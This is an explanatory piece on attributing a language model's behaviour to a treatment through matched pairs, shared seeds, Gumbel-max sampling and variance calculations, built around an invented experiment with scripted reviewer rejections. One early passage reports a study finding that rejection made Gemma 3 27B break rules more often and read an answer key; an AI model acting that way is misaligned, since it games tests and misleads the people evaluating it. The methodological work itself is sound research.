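# Matched pairs and shared seeds: attributing a language model's behaviour to a treatment

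## Two sessions that differ in one event

A matched-pair experiment on a language model compares two runs of the same model. The experimenter changes one event between the runs and keeps everything else they can control the same. For example, the model might receive a message that a reviewer accepted its work in one run and rejected it in the other. If the model carries on after the acceptance but asks to stop after the rejection, the rejection looks like the cause, because the experimenter changed nothing else.

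Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" of 1843. If a phenomenon occurs in one case and not in another, and the two cases have "every circumstance in common save one", then the circumstance in which they differ is the effect, the cause or an indispensable part of the cause of the phenomenon. No two people or hospital wards ever meet that condition. Two runs of a language model can come much closer, but the model's output is partly random, which causes most of the difficulties with the design.

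Researchers have already studied questions of this kind. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models unsolvable number puzzles and questions as easy as the capital of France, and rejected each answer with scripted replies such as "No, that's not right. Try again." On the puzzles, more than 70% of the eight-turn runs of Google's Gemma 3 27B reached at least 5 on a ten-point scale of expressed frustration, compared with less than 1% outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, report that rejection also made Gemma 3 27B more likely to break rules, and that the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. They call their results preliminary but conclude that safety tests should include a history of success and failure, because a model tested only on its first prompt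 shows its behaviour in just one state.

### Tokens, temperature and seeds

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them. Suppose the next token at temperature 1 is "continue" with probability 0.70 or "stop" with probability 0.30. The probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 2. At temperatures near zero, the software picks "continue" almost every time.

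At ordinary temperatures, the same model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Soligo and her co-authors cut off some of Gemma's answers at a neutral point, before any emotional language, and had several models continue them 50 times each. Of Gemma's own continuations, 6% expressed strong frustration. Each token becomes input for the ones after it, so a chance difference early on can grow.

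Computers usually calculate such "random" draws. A random number generator takes a starting number, the seed, and computes from it a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always yields the same sequence. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) uses this in an economic simulation, where the experimenter runs two policies under one seed that fixes all the randomness.

With language models, it is easy to fix the wrong seed. The simulation seeds in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) set the starting conditions and the order in which the agents acted, but the language model drew its tokens without a recorded seed, so the paired differences still contain sampling noise. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) is more cautious. It only numbers its repeated runs and does not assume that a provider's seed setting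 works unless the provider explicitly supports one.

A *session* is one complete run of a model, from its first prompt to its last answer, including any use of tools such as a search engine. Throughout a session, the model can see the earlier text. Duan, Li and Cai (2024) present *MacBehaviour*, a software package for behavioural experiments on language models. They distinguish experiments that present many trials in one conversation, where every earlier question and answer becomes context for the next, from experiments that open a new conversation for each trial. A new conversation starts with only the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, which do not change while the model is in use.

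### One unit under two treatments

Holland's account of causation starts from a unit, such as a person, and two treatments, *t* and *c*. The unit has two potential responses, one under *t* and one under *c*. The effect of *t* relative to *c* on that unit is the first minus the second. Nobody can observe both responses, and Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a child who spends fourth grade in a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it in the old one. In a medical example from *Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year if she had had the new surgery, but her doctors never learn this.

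One way around the problem is to average over many units. The other is to give the same unit both treatments in turn. Holland's example is a light switch. Anyone who turns on a lamp believes it would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a second ago. This belief assumes that the response does not depend on when the test takes place (temporal stability) and that the first test does not affect the second (causal transience).

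A language model is a good candidate for the same approach. Temporal stability requires the same weights in both sessions, and a provider could violate this without notice by updating a model under an unchanged name. Running the two sessions side by side, or in random order, guards against such an update. Causal transience requires that nothing carries over from the first session to the second. Starting a new conversation normally ensures this, unless the model has a memory feature or the second session reads files that the first one left in a folder. Holland also requires that each unit could have received either treatment, so the experimenter has to set the event regardless of what the model did beforehand.

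Holland adds that if the light had been flicking on and off for no apparent reason beforehand, he would doubt that he could learn anything from flicking the switch. A language model sampled at temperature 1 presents a similar problem, because its answers can vary even when nothing in the session changes. "The model" is therefore too coarse a unit. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools for language-model agents, Zhang (2026) asks experimenters to state whether their unit is a task, a task together with a seed, or a pair of runs. The unit here is a task together with a seed, in the hope that fixing the seed removes the unexplained variation. Experimenters can check this, as Joyce's doctors could not, by running the same session twice with the same event and seeing whether the answers agree.

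### An invented example

In this invented experiment, the experimenter asks a model to summarise a one-page text in five sentences. The model then receives a scripted message. In the treated session the message is "The reviewer rejected your summary", and in the comparison session it is "The reviewer accepted your summary". No reviewer exists, and the message does not depend on the summary's quality, so a good summary is as likely to be rejected as a poor one. The experimenter then asks three questions, always in this order: what the task was, how well the session is going on a scale from 1 to 10, and whether the model would like another task or prefer to stop. The response is the answer to the last question, recorded as 1 if the model asks to stop and 0 if it does not. The experimenter runs 12 such pairs and gives each pair its own seed.

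Real experiments have measured the wish to stop in other ways. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), researchers told the model it could write SWITCHCONVERSATION at any time if it would prefer a new interaction. They counted the word in any mix of capitals because models did not always copy it exactly. A direct question has the advantage of getting an answer at the same point in each session.

Each thing that the two sessions share removes a rival explanation for a difference between them:

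| Shared by both sessions | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Weights and model version | One session ran on a different or updated model |
| Instructions and source text | The rejected summary came from a harder text |
| The summary itself | The model wrote something worse, and its later answers follow from that |
| The message, apart from one word | A longer or ruder message made the difference |
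| The three questions and their order | An earlier question prompted the wish to stop |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | One session drew its tokens more adventurously |
| Seed | The luck of the draw, at least up to the message |
| A new conversation with no memory | Something from an earlier session carried over |

Because the model writes the summary, the two sessions could start from different texts. The same weights, prompt and seed ought to produce the same summary twice, but the experimenter should compare the two texts to check. A safer method is to generate one summary, save it and start both sessions from the saved text. Zhang lists this option, branching from a common recorded state, alongside shared seeds and fully independent runs.

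### The average effect

Write *Y*(rejected) for the response after a rejection and *Y*(accepted) for the response after an acceptance. The average effect is the difference between their expected values:

average effect = E[*Y*(rejected)] − E[*Y*(accepted)]

E stands for the average over all the draws that the model could make. Since the response is 0 or 1, each expected value is the probability that the model asks to stop. If, for illustration, that probability is 0.35 after a rejection and 0.15 after an acceptance, the average effect is 0.20, which means that rejection adds 20 requests to stop per 100 sessions on average.

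An experimenter who uses several tasks takes this difference for each task and averages over the tasks. Zhang defines the total effect of switching a component of an agent on or off in this way. A single pair gives only the response in the treated session minus the response in the comparison session, which can be 1, 0 or −1. The mean of these differences over many pairs estimates the average effect.

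Holland points out that the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. An experimenter could therefore estimate the average effect without pairing, from 12 sessions with rejections and 12 separate sessions with acceptances, provided that chance or the experimenter decided which session got which message.

### Assigned and naturally occurring outcomes

That proviso fails when the experimenter doesn't use a script and instead compares sessions in which the model really succeeded with ones in which it really failed, because the task and the model then determine which sessions succeed.

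Comparing failed sessions with successful ones can be badly misleading when the sessions are pooled across models and tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses data from a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 tool-using tasks three times. Of the combinations of model and task with three complete runs, 65% failed every time and 12.5% succeeded every time. Comparing all the failures with all the successes would therefore largely compare hard tasks with easy ones, or weak models with strong ones.

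Holland shows that if the treatment shifts both groups by the same amount, the gap an observer sees equals the true effect plus the gap that would have existed anyway. Suppose the true effect is 0.20, as in the invented example. Models that fail a hard task would ask to stop with probability 0.30 even after a message of acceptance, because the task was long and tangled, while models that succeed at an easy one would do so with probability 0.15. Rejection raises the first probability to 0.50, so the observer sees a gap of 0.35, of which only 0.20 is due to the rejection.

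Lee removes task difficulty as a factor by keeping the 22.5% of model-task combinations in which the same model succeeded on some runs and failed on others, and calls the result a matched-pairs comparison. This holds the model and task fixed, but not what the model wrote and did before the result. Successful runs kept closer to the set of tools that most successful runs on the task use, and one call to a tool outside that set raised the probability that the next call would also be outside it by 22.7 percentage points. Lee argues for a causal reading on the grounds that the seed is unrelated to how a run would turn out. That may well be true, but the seed produces the whole run, including its detours, error messages and length as well as its failure. If the model then asked to stop, any of these could be the reason.

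Zhang finds the same fault in studies that compare runs in which an agent chose to look up a stored skill with runs in which it did not. Because the agent sorted the runs into groups, the difference between the groups does not measure a causal effect. In one study that Zhang reviews, by Cho and Park, the runs with a lookup did better than the runs without one, yet on the tasks where a lookup occurred, the agent did worse than it did on those same tasks with skills disabled. Zhang shows that a paired comparison can still go wrong if the analyst keeps only the pairs in which a certain event occurred during the treated session. In the invented example, an experimenter would make that mistake by keeping only the pairs in which the model protested against the rejection.

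Doctors and economists use matching to try to make comparisons fairer when no experimenter assigned the treatment. For a patient who had surgery, a researcher searches the records for one who did not but has the same age, sex and stage of disease. The search can use only what someone wrote down, so two patients with identical records may still differ in a way that matters. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, propose adapting matching to the evaluation of language models.

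The experimenter makes the second session of a matched pair by copying the first and changing one thing, rather than by searching for a similar session. Everything else in the weights and text is therefore the same in both, including things nobody has thought to measure. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), the two conditions share the model, the description of each agent, the world and the starting conditions, and one condition adds a single sentence. An experimenter can also keep the text the same and change the weights. Jhaveri and her co-authors gave a fine-tuned model and its original version the same conversation history, and the fine-tuned model still showed less frustration and broke fewer rules.

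Constructed events have a drawback, which Elangovan and colleagues describe with a distinction from clinical research. An experiment has internal validity if it measures cause and effect correctly under its own conditions, and external validity if the result holds elsewhere. A scripted rejection has good internal validity but weaker external validity, because rejection outside the laboratory usually has something to do with the quality of the work. A model whose sound summary is rejected may be responding to the unfairness as much as to the failure, and the average effect includes both.

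## How a shared seed links two sessions

A seed fixes the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. The answer also depends on the model's probabilities, which change when the message changes from "accepted" to "rejected", so two sessions with the same seed can still produce different answers. How often the answers differ depends on the rule that turns probabilities and random numbers into a token.

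### From probabilities to a token

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) separates the random draw of each token into noise and a sampler. The random number generator supplies fresh noise for every token, independent of the text. The sampler is a rule that combines the noise with the model's probabilities and returns one token. It always returns the same token for the same noise and probabilities, so all the randomness comes from the noise.

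The link between two sessions is easiest to see in a shorter version of the invented experiment. The experimenter drops the first two questions and asks, right after the reviewer's message, whether the model would like another task or prefer to stop. The model answers with a single token, "continue" or "stop". Suppose it picks "stop" with probability 0.30 after an acceptance and 0.50 after a rejection, so the average effect is 0.20. Suppose also that both sessions reach the answer at the same place in the sequence of random numbers. This is easy to arrange for one token, but in long answers the link can weaken or disappear.

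One rule for picking the token is inverse transform sampling. The software lays the tokens end to end, in some order, on a line from 0 to 1, giving each token a stretch as long as its probability. It then draws a number *u* that is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If "stop" comes first, its stretch runs from 0 to 0.30 after an acceptance and from 0 to 0.50 after a rejection. A draw of 0.12 then gives "stop" in both sessions, while a draw of 0.42 gives "continue" after the acceptance and "stop" after the rejection.

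Another rule, Gumbel-max, uses a separate piece of noise for every token. The software adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the largest total:

chosen token = the token *t* with the largest value of log *p*(*t*) + *g*(*t*)

The noise *g*(*t*) comes from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. The software can compute it from a uniform draw *u* as *g* = −log(−log *u*). Suppose the noise is 0.20 for "continue" and 0.80 for "stop". After an acceptance, adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 for "continue" and −1.20 + 0.80 = −0.40 for "stop", so the model outputs "continue". After a rejection, both log probabilities are −0.69. The same noise then gives −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 for "continue" and −0.69 + 0.80 = 0.11 for "stop", so the model outputs "stop".

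This rule picks each token with the right probability. To see why, let *e* stand for −log *u*, so that a token's total is log *p* − log *e*. The token with the largest total is then the one with the smallest *e*/*p*. The number *e* behaves like the waiting time, in minutes, for an alarm that goes off at random, once per minute on average. Dividing *e* by *p* gives the waiting time for an alarm that goes off *p* times per minute on average. The rule is therefore equivalent to setting one alarm per token and picking the token whose alarm goes off first. The chance that a particular alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Since the probabilities add up to 1, that chance is *p*.

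According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, implements Gumbel-max. An experimenter who runs a model on their own computer can choose the sampling rule.

At temperatures near zero, the most probable token is chosen regardless of the noise, so the seed no longer matters. This removes chance from the sampling but makes the experiment less sensitive. If rejection raised the probability of "stop" from 0.30 to 0.49, a model at temperature zero would still answer "continue" in both sessions, and the effect would not show up in the results.

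### Counterfactual stability

With only two possible answers, the choice of rule makes little difference. When there are more, two rules that give every token the same probability can respond very differently to a change in those probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, met this problem when they asked what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment policy. They give an example with four outcomes:

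| Outcome | Original probability | New probability | New divided by original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

Suppose inverse transform sampling lists the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and the original draw gave outcome 2. The draw must have been between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the new probabilities, any draw in that range gives outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3 instead, the same draw gives outcome 4.

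The switch to outcome 3 is odd. Outcome 2 is as likely as before and outcome 3 has become less likely, yet the draw moves from 2 to 3. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that rules this out, which they call counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler picked token *s* under the original probabilities *p*. With the same noise and new probabilities *p*′, it may switch to another token *t* only if *t*'s probability has grown by a larger factor:

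*p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*) > *p*′(*s*)/*p*(*s*)

In the example, a draw that gave outcome 2 can stay at outcome 2 or move to outcome 4, but it cannot move to outcome 3.

Oberst and Sontag prove that Gumbel-max meets this condition. The noise stays the same, so the change in probabilities only adds log(*p*′/*p*) to each token's total. A token that was behind can therefore overtake the winner only if its log(*p*′/*p*) is larger than the winner's. Inverse transform sampling doesn't guarantee this, because a token's stretch can shift along the line when its neighbours' probabilities change.

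When there are only two possible answers and rejection makes "stop" more likely, counterfactual stability means that the same noise can never produce "stop" after an acceptance and "continue" after a rejection. Inverse transform sampling also rules out such pairs if it keeps "stop" at the same end of the line in both sessions. Because the sampler prevents these pairs, their absence is not evidence that rejection pushes the model in the same direction every time.

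### What the shared seed changes

Coupling two sessions through a shared seed changes only how their outputs are paired, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out. It does not alter what either session does on its own, because the random numbers from one seed are as good as those from another. Over many seeds, the model asks to stop in 50% of the sessions with a rejection, whether or not the comparison sessions use the same seeds.

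The four possible combinations of answers have these probabilities:

| After rejection | After acceptance | Shared seed | Separate seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| stop | continue | 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 |
| continue | stop | 0 | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| continue | continue | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 |

The shared-seed column depends on where the single draw falls between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.30 gives "stop" in both sessions, a draw between 0.30 and 0.50 gives "stop" only after the rejection, and a draw above 0.50 gives "continue" in both. With separate seeds, the two draws are independent, so the probability of each pair of outcomes is the product of their probabilities in the two sessions.

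Adding the first two rows gives the probability of "stop" after a rejection, which is 0.50 in both columns. Adding the first and third rows gives the probability of "stop" after an acceptance, which is 0.30 in both. The average effect is therefore 0.20 with or without a shared seed. A shared seed does not correct an experiment that measures the wrong thing, for example because the message is ambiguous.

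A shared seed does change the number of discordant pairs. With separate seeds, half of all pairs are discordant, and 15 pairs in 100 show less stopping after a rejection. With a shared seed, 20 pairs in 100 are discordant, and all of them show more stopping after a rejection. Sharing a seed can also change any other statistic that depends on how the answers are paired. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that this includes the rate at which one model beats another.

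### Why the difference becomes more precise

Write *A* for the response in the treated session, which has the rejection, and *B* for the response in the comparison session. The variance of a quantity measures how much it varies from one draw to the next. It is the average squared distance from the mean. To find the variance of *A* − *B*, let *a* be the distance of *A* from its mean and *b* the distance of *B* from its mean. The distance of *A* − *B* from its own mean is *a* − *b*, and its square is

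(*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*

Averaging each term over all the draws gives

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is the average of *ab*. It is positive if *A* and *B* tend to be above or below their means together. For responses of 0 or 1, it equals the probability that both sessions ask to stop, minus the product of each session's probability of asking to stop.

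A response that is 1 with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). In the example, Var(*A*) is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 and Var(*B*) is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. With separate seeds, the covariance is zero and the difference has variance 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46. With a shared seed, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the variance falls to 0.46 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.16.

Averaging over *M* pairs, with new seeds for each pair, divides the variance by *M*. *FlowCred* (2026), which compares prompts for a video-generating model under common seeds, gives the resulting variance as (Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*))/*M*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average effect. For the 12 invented pairs, the standard error is 0.12 with shared seeds and 0.20 with separate ones. Matching the precision of 12 shared-seed pairs would take about 35 pairs with separate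 seeds, so sharing seeds reduces the number of pairs needed by about 65%. A significance test on 12 shared-seed pairs may still have a poor chance of detecting the effect.

Simulation researchers have long used the same method under the name "common random numbers". *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) calls it a standard technique for comparing simulated populations with and without an intervention. The gain in precision depends on the covariance between the paired results. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* concludes that if the paired results are uncorrelated, a paired comparison is as precise as an independent one.

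For one-token answers, the gain depends on how much the treatment changes the probabilities:

| Stop after acceptance | Stop after rejection | Variance, separate seeds | Variance, shared seed | Pairs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0 | all but one |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 89% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 65% |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.09 | 5% |

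If the treatment has no effect on the probabilities, two sessions with a shared seed always give the same answer. With separate seeds, 42 pairs in 100 would be discordant by luck alone. If the treatment almost reverses the model's preference, luck causes few of the discordant pairs, so sharing a seed removes few of them.

The covariance can also be negative, in which case sharing a seed increases the variance of the difference. Suppose the software uses inverse transform sampling but puts "stop" at the beginning of the line after a rejection and at the end after an acceptance. This could happen if it sorted the tokens by probability and the order of the two answers changed. The model would ask to stop after a rejection on draws below 0.50 and after an acceptance on draws above 0.70, so no draw would make it ask in both sessions. The covariance would be −0.15 and the variance of the difference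 0.76, much higher than with separate seeds. The average effect would still be 0.20.

A positive covariance makes only the estimated difference more precise. With twelve sessions that include a rejection, the estimated probability of stopping after a rejection has a standard error of 0.14, regardless of the results in the comparison sessions. Shared seeds make an estimate of the overall stopping rate, averaged over both messages, less precise, because the covariance adds to the variance of an average.

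### One seed per pair

The calculation assumes that each pair has its own seed. If all 12 pairs in one scenario used the same seed, a single draw would determine the outcome of every pair. With probability 0.20 every pair would be discordant, and otherwise none would be. The standard error would be 0.40, the same as for one pair, although the experimenter would have run 24 sessions.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this kind of link can arise by accident. He had small models answer the same benchmark questions many times and looked for groups of questions that they got right or wrong together. He found no such groups in 12 experiments where every answer had its own seed. In an experiment where all the questions in one pass shared a seed, the questions clearly fell into groups, mainly by the letter of the correct answer, because a draw that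 made "B" more likely for one question made it more likely for others too. Ali recommends a separate seed for every sampled answer. A matched pair is a deliberate exception, in which the experimenter gives the same seed to the two sessions whose results they intend to subtract.

Using different source texts in different pairs would weaken such an accidental link but not remove it. It would also add another source of covariance, because the two sessions in a pair share their text as well as their seed. Suppose half the texts are dull and half are pleasant. When the text is dull, the model asks to stop with probability 0.50 after an acceptance and 0.70 after a rejection. When it is pleasant, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.30. The averages are still 0.30 and 0.50. If each session had its own randomly chosen text and its own seed, the variance of the difference would be 0.46. Using the same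 text in both sessions but separate seeds lowers it to 0.38, so sharing the text helps even when the experimenter cannot control the seed. Sharing the seed as well lowers the variance to 0.16.

### Shared seeds on benchmark questions

Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured the gain on real models, comparing which of two models answers more questions correctly. To explain why luck matters in such a comparison, they imagine an evaluator who receives two copies of the same model without knowing they are identical. With independent draws, the copies will answer some questions differently, and the evaluator may need many answers to conclude that they are equally good.

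Their main experiments used six models from Meta's Llama family. Three were ordinary models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and three were compressed versions of the 8-billion-weight model that store its weights with less numerical precision. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions in subjects such as computer science, and could reply only with the letter A, B, C or D. The researchers used Gumbel-max sampling at temperature 0.7 and ran each question with 10 different seeds. They treated the difference in scores over a large set of answers as the true difference, and checked how far estimates from smaller samples were from it.

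One experiment compared models with 1 and 3 billion weights on college computer science questions. Shared seeds needed 40% fewer samples than independent ones to estimate the difference between the two models' rates of correct answers with an average error of about 0.034. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but sharing seeds made essentially no difference for very different models, whose scores had almost no correlation.

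Sharing seeds did not always save many samples. Among pairs of models from Alibaba's Qwen family, it saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of the pairs on the computer science questions. That share was about 61% on school mathematics problems, where the models replied with a single number, and about 32% on programming problems. A program is much longer than a letter or a number, which gives the two outputs more opportunity to diverge, but the experiment does not separate this from other differences between the benchmarks.

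These experiments compare two models on one prompt, whereas a matched pair compares one model under two messages. The mathematics is the same because the sampler receives only probabilities and noise, and changing the message or the model affects it only by altering the probabilities. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that a shared seed always lowers the variance if there are only two possible one-token answers, both models give each answer a nonzero probability, and the sampler satisfies counterfactual stability. The proof depends only on the models' two probabilities, so it also covers one model choosing between "continue" and "stop" after an acceptance and after a rejection.

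With more than two possible tokens, the guarantee for Gumbel-max holds only if the two sets of probabilities are close enough. A rating from 1 to 10 falls under this weaker guarantee if the model writes it as a single token. Sharing noise is easier in a matched pair because both sessions use the same model and therefore the same vocabulary. Two different models may divide text into different tokens, which makes noise hard to share between them.

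The percentages do not carry over, because they depend on how similar the Llama models are to one another, which does not show how similar a model's answers are after an acceptance and after a rejection. The saving could exceed 75% if the message barely affects the model, or be almost zero if it changes the model's behaviour completely. An experimenter can estimate the saving by running a few dozen pairs and calculating the covariance. Sharing seeds adds no computing time, so even a small gain may be worth having.

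### Reading the probabilities directly

For one-token answers, Corvelo Benz and colleagues mention an even better method in a footnote. The experimenter can read the probability the model gives an answer under each version of the text and subtract one from the other. In the invented example, the model processes each version once and gives "stop" a probability of 0.50 with the rejection and 0.30 with the acceptance. The effect for this text is exactly 0.20, and the experimenter needs no seeds or repeated sessions.

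Several practical problems can spoil this. The model may have separate tokens for "stop", "Stop" and "stop" with a space in front, so the experimenter has to add up their probabilities. Some probability may go to other words, such as the beginning of "I would rather stop", so the experimenter should also report the total probability of the two expected answers. Some companies that sell access to models do not reveal the probabilities.

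The method also gives exact probabilities only for the particular text that comes before the answer. Across 12 source texts, the effect will vary, and the average over the 12 is still an estimate of the average over all such texts. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the final probabilities depend on that reasoning. It may give "stop" a probability of 0.95 after one chain of reasoning and 0.02 after another. The experimenter must then sample the reasoning many times and average the final probabilities. This is still more precise than recording each answer as 0 or 1, because it removes the randomness from sampling the last token.

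Many responses that interest safety researchers have no such token. For example, whether an agent breaks a rule during a long task depends on hundreds of choices, and an experimenter can only find out by running the session.

### Many independent sessions

An experimenter who can easily run many sessions can do so without linking them through a shared seed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this on a large scale in *Would this change your answer?* with CHIVE, a system they developed at Anthropic and its fellows programme. CHIVE looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tries to find out what in the prompt caused it. It first collects 30 responses to each prompt. A second model reads them and picks out an unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes.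 A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, the researchers had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds the second number to a random whole number below the first, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters *a* and *b* without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

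The rate fell by 83 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points. An effect that large is obvious without shared seeds, but the invented effect of 20 points would be much harder to see. With 30 independent sessions for each message, the standard error would be 12 points, about the same as for 12 pairs with shared seeds. Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding intermediate effects. In their questions testing whether other models can predict the result of an edit, they count the edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15.

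To save money, they used only 10 responses per prompt for their training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later did the same with a Qwen model at temperature 1. Ten responses are few even for detecting large effects. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit doesn't affect it. With 10 responses before the edit and 10 after, the measured rate will still move by 50 percentage points or more about 4% of the time. With 30 before and 30 after, this would happen less than once in 5,000 edits. Some wrong labels may be tolerable in training data, where thousands of other examples outweigh them, but not in an experiment that tests a single treatment.

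Independent sessions do not need a shared seed, so they work even if the provider does not support seeds, with any sampler and with answers of any length. The invented experiment would need 35 sessions with each message instead of 12. The extra sessions are trivial if each answer is one word, but could require a lot of computation if an agent works on each task for several hours.

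## When the same seed no longer gives the same randomness

In the short version of the invented experiment, one shared draw decides the model's one-token answer. In the full version, the model answers two other questions first. By the time it says whether it would like to stop, it may have written 50 tokens, or several thousand if it reasons before it answers. The two sessions still have the same seed, but the draw that decides the last answer may differ between them, and so may the text before that answer.

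Losing the shared randomness does not bias the estimate of the average effect, but it can make the estimate less precise. If the two sessions in each pair no longer share any randomness, 12 pairs with shared seeds give no more precision than 12 pairs with separate seeds.

### After the first different token

Changing "accepted" to "rejected" alters the probabilities of all the tokens that follow, most of them only slightly. The model's answers stay identical as long as the shared noise selects the same token in both sessions. Sooner or later, the probabilities differ enough that the same noise selects different tokens. From then on, the probabilities differ because both the reviewer's message and the model's own earlier words are different.

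Suppose two sessions whose answers have been identical so far have a 2% chance of differing at the next token. The chance that they are still identical after n tokens is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after 10 tokens, 36% after 50, 13% after 100 and 2% after 200. In real text, the chance of differing varies from token to token. After "New", the token "York" may be nearly certain in both sessions, while the first word of a sentence could often be any of many words, so most splits will happen at the few tokens where many choices are plausible.

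The last answers can stay linked after a split. Suppose the model describes its task keenly half the time and wearily half the time. After an acceptance, it asks to stop with probability 0.10 if the description was keen and 0.50 if it was weary. After a rejection, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70. The averages are still 0.30 after an acceptance and 0.50 after a rejection. Suppose also that the same draw decides the last answer in both sessions.

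If the two descriptions always match in tone, the variance of the difference is 0.16, the same as for the one-token answer. If the texts have diverged and their tones are unrelated, a quarter of the pairs have a keen description after the rejection and a weary one after the acceptance. In those pairs the model is more likely to stop after the acceptance (0.50) than after the rejection (0.30). Across all pairs, the model then stops only after the rejection in 25 of 100 and only after the acceptance in 5 of 100. The variance rises to 0.26, so the experimenter needs about 20 pairs to match the precision of the original 12.

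Counterfactual stability does not prevent the five reversed pairs, because it applies to a single token drawn under two sets of probabilities, and in these pairs chance has already changed the text before the last token.

### Draws in the wrong place

A program usually takes the next number in the seed's sequence whenever it needs one, so two runs with the same seed may use the same numbers for different things. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* illustrates this with a simulated epidemic, run once without a vaccine and once with it. In the vaccine run, the program draws an extra number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine protects them. Even if the vaccine is a placebo that protects nobody, these extra draws make every later event, such as a recovery or a meeting between two people, use a different number, so the two epidemics can unfold differently.

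A smaller example in the same paper has two people who cannot infect each other. The program draws a number to decide whether person 1 falls ill and, if so, draws another for the incubation time. It then draws a number to decide whether person 2 falls ill. Suppose person 2 falls ill on any number below 0.40, and the second and third numbers in the sequence are 0.35 and 0.62. Without a vaccine, person 1 falls ill and the program uses 0.35 for the incubation time, so person 2 gets 0.62 and stays healthy. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation draw. Person 2 then gets 0.35 and falls ill, so vaccinating person 1 appears to have infected person 2.

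Each run is still a valid simulation of its own scenario, but the covariance between the runs can shrink to zero or become negative.

The paper proposes a requirement called *execution invariance*: any event that occurs in both scenarios must use the same random number in both, whatever happened before it. In symbols,

noise for event *e* = *g*(seed, label of *e*)

where *g* is a fixed function and the label identifies the event without reference to the run's history. The placebo provides a partial test. If a placebo changes the results, the program violates the requirement. If it changes nothing, the program may still violate it somewhere else.

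Modellers have long reduced the problem by giving each class of events, such as infections or births, its own sequence of random numbers. An extra birth then doesn't change the numbers used for infections, but an extra infection still shifts the numbers used for all later infections. The paper recommends *event-keyed* draws instead. A counter-based generator computes each number directly from the seed and a label such as "infection, person 2", rather than taking the next number in a sequence. If person 1 never falls ill, the program never draws person 1's incubation number, and person 2's number stays the same.

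### A new seed for each answer

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* is about simulated populations. Applying its rule to conversations with a language model is an extension that the paper neither makes nor tests, but the problem has the same form. Suppose the model describes its task in 31 tokens after the rejection and 28 after the acceptance. If one sequence of draws runs through the whole session, later answers in the treated session use draws three places further along the sequence. Even one extra word in the first answer is enough to give the last answer different draws in the two sessions.

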